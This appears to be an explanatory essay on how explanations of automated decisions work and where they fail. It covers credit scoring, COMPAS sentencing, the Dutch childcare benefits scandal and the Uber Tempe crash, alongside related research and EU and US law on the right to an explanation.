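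| Attribution for the refused applicant | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants | Compared with narrowly approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Missed payments | −5 | −8 | −9 |
| Postcode default rate | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | −14 | −23 | −11.5 |

The lender could truthfully name either income or the missed payment as the main reason, and include the postcode or leave it out. Bordt and colleagues got a similar result with an artificial dataset of two groups. When they changed the reference data from one group to the whole dataset, almost all the importance assigned to one feature moved to another.

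Even if the method, settings and reference data are fixed, the explanation depends on which model the lender trained. On data about diabetes patients, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. For a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that held for a boosted tree model also held for a logistic regression with nearly the same accuracy. In another test, the SHAP charts for a breast cancer model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from those for a model trained on random labels, which was 36% accurate.

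Other researchers have shown that a provider who sets out to deceive can produce explanations that hide discrimination. Experiments by Bordt and colleagues show that a provider has considerable freedom even without trying to deceive.

### What people can learn from an honest explanation

Even if the lender is honest and calculates everything correctly, the applicant may learn very little about how the model works. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which examines what an explanation of one output reveals about the model's other outputs. This matters because people use explanations to draw conclusions about those other outputs. An applicant who learns that a low income reduced their score will probably infer that earning more would raise it.

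Here are two models for which that inference gives different results. Let x be the applicant's income in units of €10,000, and keep their other details the same. The loan model is then a straight line, f, while another lender might use a curve, g:

$$f(x) = 45 + 5(x-3) \qquad\qquad g(x) = 45 + 5(x-3) - 5(x-3)^2$$

The applicant earns €30,000, so x = 3 and both models give a score of 45. Both also have the same gradient at that point: the score rises by 5 points per €10,000 of income. Many explanation methods, including LIME, compute some variant of the gradient.

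| Income | Score from f | Score from g |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 40 | 35 |
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 45 | 45 |
| €40,000 | 50 | 45 |
| €50,000 | 55 | 35 |

If the applicant found a job that paid €50,000, f would give them the 55 points they need for the loan, but g would give them 10 points fewer than they have now. Nobody could tell from the score and gradient alone which model the lender uses.

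To define "informative", Günther and colleagues start with what the recipient already knows about the model. Let 𝓕 be the set of all functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees. Let f now stand for the lender's actual model, whatever it is, x₀ for the applicant's details and E(f, x₀) for the explanation. The applicant first learns the score, which rules out some functions, and then the explanation, which may rule out more:

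$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

Ruling out a few functions isn't enough, because those that remain may still allow every possible treatment of other people. So Günther and colleagues imagine drawing a random sample, S, of other people. For each set of functions, they consider every combination of scores that its members could give to the people in S, written 𝓕|S. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

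$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

In words, the explanation must have some chance of ruling out a combination of scores that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, since learning a little about people very similar to the applicant is enough to meet it. Yet all four types of explanation the researchers studied can fail to meet it.

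| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with limited steepness | Both the steepness and how fast it changes are limited |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a certain maximum depth |
| Anchors (a condition under which the decision rarely changes) | A tree of any depth | The tree has a certain maximum depth, or the decision never changes under the condition |
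| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a certain maximum depth, or no closer case gets a different decision |

The failures all occur because the maker can make the model as complicated as they like, so it can behave one way at the applicant's exact details and completely differently a tiny distance away. This is a problem even for a model that is a straight line apart from wiggles too small to affect any decision. A tiny wiggle can be very steep, so the gradient at one point may have nothing to do with the overall slope.

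SHAP reflects the model's behaviour over a wider area, but a deep enough tree can treat each person in the sample separately without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The same is true if the model adds up a separate tree for each input, even though SHAP correctly recovers each input's contribution in such models. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful and still uninformative. For these complicated models, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative.

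Limits on complexity help because they prevent sudden changes. Suppose the applicant knows that the gradient can't change by more than β for each extra €10,000 of income. The score s(x) then has to stay close to the straight line:

$$\big|\,s(x) - [45 + 5(x-3)]\,\big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x-3)^2$$

If β is 1, the score at €50,000 must be between 53 and 57, and an income of €58,000 would certainly be enough for the loan. If β is 10, as the curve g requires, the score at €50,000 could be anywhere from 35 to 75.

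Limiting a tree's depth works by restricting how many different scores it can give. A tree with at most three yes/no questions per person can give up to eight different scores. One is used for the applicant, and the other seven can be set to any values for seven other people. A counterfactual uses one more, which reduces the number of other people to six.

A counterfactual can be informative even about a very complicated model if it is the closest case to the applicant with a different decision, because every closer case must get the same decision as the applicant. The smallest change, which Wachter and colleagues describe as ideal, would produce this closest case. In practice, programs search for a close case and can't guarantee that it is the closest.

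### Limits of the proofs

Explanations can still be true despite these results. It may be true that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, and if somebody else missed that payment, the applicant needs to know little more about the model. The theorems don't account for this because they assume inputs that vary continuously, so a random sample almost never includes that exact case, but real credit files contain many whole numbers, such as counts of missed payments.

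The proofs are also about what people can rule out with certainty. Few lenders would use a model as strange as g, so an applicant who guesses that more income would help is probably right. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future research. They cover only tabular data, not text or language models, and they stress that an informative explanation isn't necessarily useful.

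Unlike the experiments on the provider's freedom, the theorems apply even when nobody has opposing interests. But they are less of a problem for a developer, who can treat an explanation as a hint and run more tests, which is why Günther and colleagues still consider these methods useful for debugging. A refused applicant would need to know how complicated the model is, and would have to trust the lender's answer unless someone independent had checked it.

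### Explanations persuade as well as inform

People may accept a decision more readily after an explanation, even if they learned little from it. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from 10 November 2026, reports an experiment on this from University College Dublin's Smurfit business school and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

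On a seven-point scale, people's intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute this to people's sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of this sense of fairness and accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

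The press release presents these results as good news for courts, but fewer appeals are good only if the people who give up had no case. An explanation can help people see that they have no case, as an American participant in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops pointed out. But the reported averages don't distinguish rulings that deserved an appeal from those that didn't.

Suppose 100 people lose in court, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation. That makes 10 justified appeals and 40 unjustified ones. If an explanation reduces the rate to 40% in both groups, the court hears 10 fewer appeals, but two of those would have been justified. A good explanation would discourage only unjustified appeals.

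Some evidence suggests that explanations raise trust without making people more discerning. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that explanations of single predictions did not help people trust an AI system when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. In an earlier study by Lai and Tan, which the paper discusses, explanations tended to make people more willing to accept the system's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. People's results still improved, but only because the system was much better at the task than they were.

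Explanations have a limited effect on how people see a decision. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that making an AI judge's rulings more interpretable narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment with 929 people that varied both the outcome and the amount of transparency. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness and trust. In the court study, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale even with an explanation.

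People who have lost their home or benefits may react differently from people imagining a ruling. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how people evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose cases went through them.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask whether the explanations courts give the parties in a case must be faithful or only plausible. The court experiment is a good reason to insist on faithfulness, because if a merely plausible explanation also discourages appeals, a court could gain people's trust without deserving it.

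### Reasons for withholding information

Organisations can have legitimate reasons not to explain everything, such as preventing gaming. Gaming means changing an input to get a better result without changing what the input is supposed to measure. For example, registering at a relative's address in a richer postcode could raise someone's credit score without making them less likely to default, whereas starting to pay bills on time would also make them a safer borrower. If many people registered at relatives' addresses, postcodes would stop predicting defaults. That is a reason to keep secret which postcodes lower a score, but also a reason not to rely on postcodes. The argument for secrecy is stronger for fraud detection, because publishing the patterns that trigger an alert would help people commit fraud.

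Privacy matters when an explanation contains information about somebody else. A lender that justifies a refusal by describing a similar borrower who defaulted might reveal that person's finances, especially in a small town. But counterfactuals and attributions mostly use the applicant's own details, so the lender can often protect privacy by using one of those instead.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The loan formula consists of a starting value and three weights, so a competitor could work out all of it from the scores of four well-chosen applicants. A boosted tree ensemble would take far more scores to work out, and one counterfactual reveals very little of it. Post-hoc methods appeal to companies partly because they can be used without disclosing the model, but a recipient who can't see the model can't check the explanation against it.

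All three are reasons to limit who sees which information, but not to let the lender pick the explanation that suits it best. A regulator or court can examine a model in confidence. The EU's highest court has taken this approach to trade secrets in a credit case.

### Limiting the explainer's choices

One remedy is to use interpretable models. If the lender published its formula, applicants could calculate any counterfactual without depending on the lender's choice of method. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting. The remedy works only if the lender publishes the model, because a lender that keeps an interpretable model secret can still select which reasons to send. Even a lender that publishes its model has chosen the inputs, and may have chosen one of several equally accurate formulas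 that give different reasons for the same refusal.

A regulator could instead prescribe one explanation method, along with its settings and reference data. All lenders would then have to explain their decisions in the same way, and none could search through a hundred counterfactuals for the most convenient one. Lenders could still choose a model that gives convenient explanations. Inspectors could in principle find some deliberate tampering by reading the code, but they would struggle to argue that a lender should have used a different, equally accurate model. Prescribing a method still seems worthwhile, because retraining a model to get more convenient explanations takes much more work than changing a setting.

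Bordt and colleagues' preferred remedy is to let an independent examiner test the system. An examiner who can submit invented applications and see the decisions doesn't need the lender's explanations and can measure approval rates for different groups directly. An examiner who also has the code and training data could retrain the model and see what changes. This takes skilled staff and a lot of time, and for a system built by a large team it may be practically impossible.

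Bordt and colleagues even call the explanations useless once an examiner has this access. That is reasonable for explanations the lender supplies. But an examiner who finds a gap between groups still has to locate its source, and explanation methods may help with that. Bordt and colleagues allow for this by accepting that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

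An examiner who studies thousands of decisions may never look at a given refusal, so applicants also need some access of their own. They could check their files for errors, since an error can be enough to justify reversing the decision. They could also put a limited number of questions to the model, as Huang and Grote propose. The lender could make its formula harder to copy by answering "approved" or "refused" without disclosing the scores.

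## Risk scoring in credit, criminal justice and welfare

Applicants who are refused credit can usually question a lender's model only if a law requires the lender to answer. Lenders have scored borrowers for decades, so credit law covers explanations in more detail than most other law. Courts and welfare agencies use similar scores to estimate who will commit a crime or claim money they aren't entitled to, but they often have weaker duties to explain the scores.

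### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

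*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, is a ruling on credit scoring by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. According to the judgment, the German credit agency SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted. SCHUFA added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

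The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a serious decision about them solely by automated means. SCHUFA said it made no decisions. The lender did make one, but it couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA kept the calculation secret. If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score. The German court hearing OQ's case noticed this gap and asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision.

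The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself automated decision-making under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, as the National Law Review reports. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's account that lenders nearly always refuse applicants with poor scores. The ruling is therefore less clear about a lender that treats an outside score as one consideration among several.

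The administrative court in Wiesbaden later applied the ruling, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the specific factors and weights behind a rejected borrower's score of 85.96%, and it told the data protection authority to enforce the duty to explain them.

### What the company has to explain

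The SCHUFA judgment settled who owes an explanation but not what the explanation must contain. That question came up in Austria after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK was puzzled because her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data.

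An Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough, and another had to decide what would be. It appointed an expert, whose list of minimum disclosures appears in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Applied to the invented loan model, the list looks like this:

| What the expert wanted the company to disclose | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | €30,000 income, one missed payment, a postcode with 5% defaults |
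| The mathematical formula | 50 + 5 × income − 10 × missed payments − 2 × postcode default rate |
| The value the person received for each factor | +15, −10 and −10 |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | Whether the lender treats €30,000 and €34,000 as the same income |

The ranges matter because many scorecards sort people into bands. If every income from €30,000 to €39,999 earned the same points, a raise from €30,000 to €35,000 would not change an applicant's score. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. CK could then have checked whether the company used the rule it described.

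The CJEU requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person understands which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

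For the refused loan applicant, this might mean a letter naming the three inputs, showing whether each counted for or against the application, and explaining that the lender would have approved the loan without the missed payment. The explanation must also be faithful, because it has to describe what was "actually applied". A lender that used postcodes couldn't satisfy the court with a plausible letter about income.

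Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't impose such a general exclusion. A company that believes the explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

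This is a reasonable answer to a real conflict, because the list of scores that CK needed for checking could also help a competitor work out the formula, and it concerned other people's finances. But it leaves the checking to officials. In "*Dun & Bradstreet*: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR", Metikoš argues that the judgment strengthens people's ability to assess these systems independently but also weakens it, by excluding in-depth technical information and making them go through a burdensome balancing procedure. Someone refused a €10 phone contract may well give up before completing that procedure.

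The judgment also leaves lenders much of their freedom. *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026) notes that the court didn't settle what counts as meaningful information. In *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) find that the rules don't specify how to verify that an explanation is faithful or stop a company from choosing the most convenient of several plausible explanations. They propose an intermediary, governed by public rules, that would give consumers and supervisors standard disclosures about how secret models behave.

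### Newer rights in the EU

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU have also had rights under a new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a borrower doesn't have to show that the lender drew strongly on a score. Borrowers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own point of view and request a review.

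The directive also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. An applicant could argue that their neighbours' defaults aren't part of their own financial circumstances. German law already prohibits scores based exclusively on address data and requires companies that use such data to tell the person beforehand. The loan model would meet the first requirement because it also uses income and missed payments.

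Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a broader right. People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems. The date matters less for loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It could matter more for welfare and policing, which the Act also lists as high-risk areas.

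These laws don't all require the same kind of explanation. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined data protection, product safety and liability, and the checks that company managers must make before relying on advice. It concluded that each legal basis requires explanation methods with different properties.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to turn such requirements into a ranking. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. They then divided the ratings by five and averaged them within three categories. For Article 86, resistance to deliberate manipulation counted half as much as stability, because they judged that the law only partly requires it. The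 overall score is the average of the three categories. Working through their ratings gives these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (simple rules fitted with help from SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
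| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. They asked ChatGPT for first estimates of the ratings, then used their own judgement to revise every one after reading the literature. SHAP's rating of 4 for stability is for a fixed model and input, and doesn't reflect how much the result depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

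The ranking also leaves out half of what Article 86 requires. None of the ten methods can explain the system's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee looked at the score and could overrule it. SHAP, the top-ranked method, doesn't supply counterfactuals, the only kind of information the CJEU specifically suggested.

### Explanation without justification

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that sending each refused loan applicant a SHAP chart would be a "regulatory fiction", even if the chart were accurate, because it would formally meet the lender's duty to explain while giving the applicant nothing they can use.

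Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons they can give for it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not to describe the neurons that fired or how their mind wandered during the hearing. Technical explanation methods describe something closer to the neurons. A Polish court that relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski argues that a bank relying on a scoring company shouldn't be able to either.

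On this view, the right to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive already includes a right to a justification. The explanation must cover the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic, and borrowers can't use their right to respond without arguments to respond to. A justification for the refused applicant would set out the facts in the file, the lending rule and contract terms that apply, and why a missed payment is relevant to this loan. Official EU guidance supports this reading, since under it organisations should explain why they consider each category of data relevant.

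Some evidence supports Górski's claim that technical explanations confuse people. In research he cites, including his own, lawyers shown the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP weren't sure how to interpret highlighted passages of text, and tax lawyers found the explanations completely unlike what they normally worked with. This is weaker evidence about borrowers, and about counterfactuals, which are much easier to read than a heatmap.

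The argument is convincing about what a technical explanation lacks, but a good justification can have little to do with how the decision was made. If a lender's model rejected an applicant mainly because of their postcode, an employee could still find a missed payment in the file and write a persuasive letter about it. An appeal court can judge a ruling by the judge's written reasons because those reasons have to support the result by themselves, but an applicant who wants to object to the use of postcodes needs to know that the model used them.

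Borrowers therefore need both, and the technical part can help test the justification. If the letter gives the missed payment as the reason, someone can remove that payment from the file and run the model again. This check is especially important for Górski's next project, in which a large language model would write the justifications with help from explanation methods and a set of logical rules. He acknowledges that such models can invent facts and produce justifications that only seem convincing.

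### US law: reasons without a test of outcomes

In the United States, the duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit is much older and comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. But the official commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The CJEU demands more, since CK was entitled to know both which data the company had used and how it had used them.

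*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) compares these notices with counterfactuals, because both single out a few features and leave the rest of the model hidden. Both are useful only under certain conditions, one of which is that the model stays the same. Suppose the refused applicant spends two years raising their income to €50,000, which brings their score to 55. If the lender has raised its cut-off to 60 in the meantime, it will refuse them again. Another condition is that a feature affects only the decision at hand. This fails when someone takes a second job to raise their income, because the job changes much more than their credit score.

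The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how the duty applies to modern models. In the first, from 2022, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it warned them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the duty remains, but the agency has withdrawn its clearest statement that lenders using black-box models must meet it.

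A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever the lender intended. Under the old "effects test", such a practice could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer advocacy centre that opposes the change, quotes the new text as stating that the Act doesn't provide for the effects test.

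In the earlier loan example, group B's average score was nine points below group A's, and the postcode deduction accounted for four of those points. Suppose group B is an ethnic minority and the lower scores lead to more refusals. Under the old test, its members could challenge the deduction with statistics. The lender would then have had to show that postcodes helped it predict defaults, and it could still have lost if a model without them worked about as well. Under the new rule, group B's members have to show that the lender used postcodes intending to disadvantage them. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* confirms that intentional discrimination, including through proxies, remains illegal.

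Lenders don't have to change their refusal letters, because the agency left the section of Regulation B on notices to refused applicants untouched, according to NCLC. An applicant still learns that the lender counted a missed payment against them and can point out that it belongs to someone else. US credit regulation thus still requires explanations for accountability but no longer applies one of its main tests of fairness. The letters can't replace that test because they don't compare groups.

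The change also affects which explanations are useful. A calculation showing that postcodes account for four points of a gap could once have been central to a case. It can still raise suspicion, but evidence of intention is more likely to be found in emails, design documents and records of the alternatives the lender rejected.

The CFPB argues that the effects test had no basis in the Act's wording. NCLC replies that regulators and courts had read the Act as allowing the test for fifty years, and that the Supreme Court has approved it under similar laws. Fair housing groups have asked a federal court to strike the rule down. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and over other loans under some state laws, so large lenders still have reasons to measure their approval rates.

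### COMPAS and the secret score

A defendant facing prison has more at stake than a borrower but may learn less about the score. In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in a car that had been used in a shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS, the commercial risk score, had rated him high risk. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made it kept the formula secret.

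In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court also ruled that the score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing it must carry warnings, including that the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies suggest the score may treat minorities unfairly.

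Loomis received a justification from a judge but no technical explanation of the score the judge had seen, which is the opposite of the gap that worries Górski. Górski says the courts accepted the secrecy because a separate rationale existed. The CJEU's procedure would allow a court to examine the formula in confidence, but the court in Loomis didn't do so, and one of its justices complained that the court didn't understand how COMPAS worked.

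Access to the inputs helps, but it isn't always enough. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record, was denied parole after a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that he found a wrong answer on his questionnaire but couldn't show how much it had affected the score, because the weights were secret. The loan applicant with a false missed payment, by contrast, can redo the sum and get 55.

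The best-known argument about COMPAS concerns fairness. Journalists at ProPublica, in *Machine Bias* (2016), compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Their figures for those rated medium or high risk and those rated low were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high rating | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
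| Reoffended, but had a low rating | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high rating, and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica called the score biased because black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that such a rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten of the people who received one reoffended. Both descriptions are correct. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risky (FPR) depends on the other rates:

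$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people with a medium or high rating who reoffend, and TPR is the share of reoffenders who had such a rating. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 61% and a TPR of 65% for both groups, the FPR at Broward County's reoffending rates would still have been 44% for black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Much of the gap therefore follows from the difference in recorded reoffending. Policing may partly explain that difference, because the data record who faced new charges, not who committed crimes.

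Both sides could calculate these rates without knowing how COMPAS worked, and a full explanation of the model wouldn't have settled which rate to equalise. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that the dispute over fairness distracted people from the model's secrecy, which is an easier problem to solve. They partly reconstructed COMPAS from its outputs and found that its score didn't seem to depend linearly on age, contrary to its creators' description. Because the black defendants in the data were younger on average, an analyst who guesses wrongly how the score depends on age can mistake an effect of age for an effect of race.

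Rudin had also shown that COMPAS's secrecy added little accuracy, since a rule short enough to memorise predicted rearrest in Broward County about as well. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check it in seconds, and could object that it treats young men as risky because of their age and sex.

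Rudin and colleagues are right that secrecy is the first problem for someone in Rodríguez's position, who can't contest his score until he knows how much the wrong answer changed it. It is less clear that secrecy is the first problem for fairness. ProPublica found the gap in error rates while the scoring formula was secret, and the formula for the false positive rate (FPR) applies equally to a public rule.

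### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check for errors and fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores but received no information about why the scores were high.

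This human review did little to protect families. Officials had only a warning that something might be wrong with an application. Had they known that it scored highly partly because the parent was foreign, they could have objected, or at least discounted the score. Górski cites the affair as an example of authorities accepting a result because the "computer said so". Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and some who obtained their files found many pages blacked out.

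The useful explanations came years later and were for people other than the affected families. Journalists, members of parliament and the Dutch data protection authority established that the tax authority had used nationality to select people for checks. The data protection authority called this discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year. These disclosures served fairness by showing that the model treated foreign applicants differently, and public accountability by allowing parliament and a regulator to act. They came too late for accountability to individual families, who needed to know what they were accused of while they could still respond.

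Explaining the model sooner would have prevented only part of the harm. The tax authority also investigated whole groups of parents because they used a suspect childcare agency, and it applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake. A parent who had received €20,000 and couldn't prove a payment of a few hundred euros might have to return all of it. A letter in 2014 explaining exactly how nationality affected the score would not have reduced that debt. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

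## Autonomous driving

A self-driving car can kill someone within seconds of a mistake, and the victim may be a pedestrian who never chose to rely on the system. A bank or welfare agency, by contrast, can correct a wrong decision later and repay at least some of the loss.

An autonomous car first has to turn sensor data into a description of its surroundings. The car Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 used cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software detected objects, classified each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other", and predicted where each would go. It then planned a path around them and adjusted the steering and speed to follow that path. Many newer systems replace most of these steps with one neural network that turns camera images into a planned path.

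An autonomous car repeats its calculation many times a second, and nobody can rerun it later unless the car saved its sensor data. This makes its decisions harder to review than a loan decision, which the lender makes once and can check months later by rerunning the model on the same file. A pedestrian also can't use an explanation to contest the car's decision before it takes effect. For people outside the car, accountability therefore depends almost entirely on what investigators can reconstruct afterwards.

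### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

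| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
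| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's sensors detected the woman in time for it to stop. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it couldn't tell that she was walking steadily across the road, so it treated her as stationary or assumed she would travel along a lane as vehicles do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

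The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

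The delay in braking probably mattered less than the lost tracking history. Uber's software also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking from the moment of recognition would have reduced the speed by only about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives an impact speed of 20 to 25 mph. To avoid the crash, the software would have had to predict her path much earlier.

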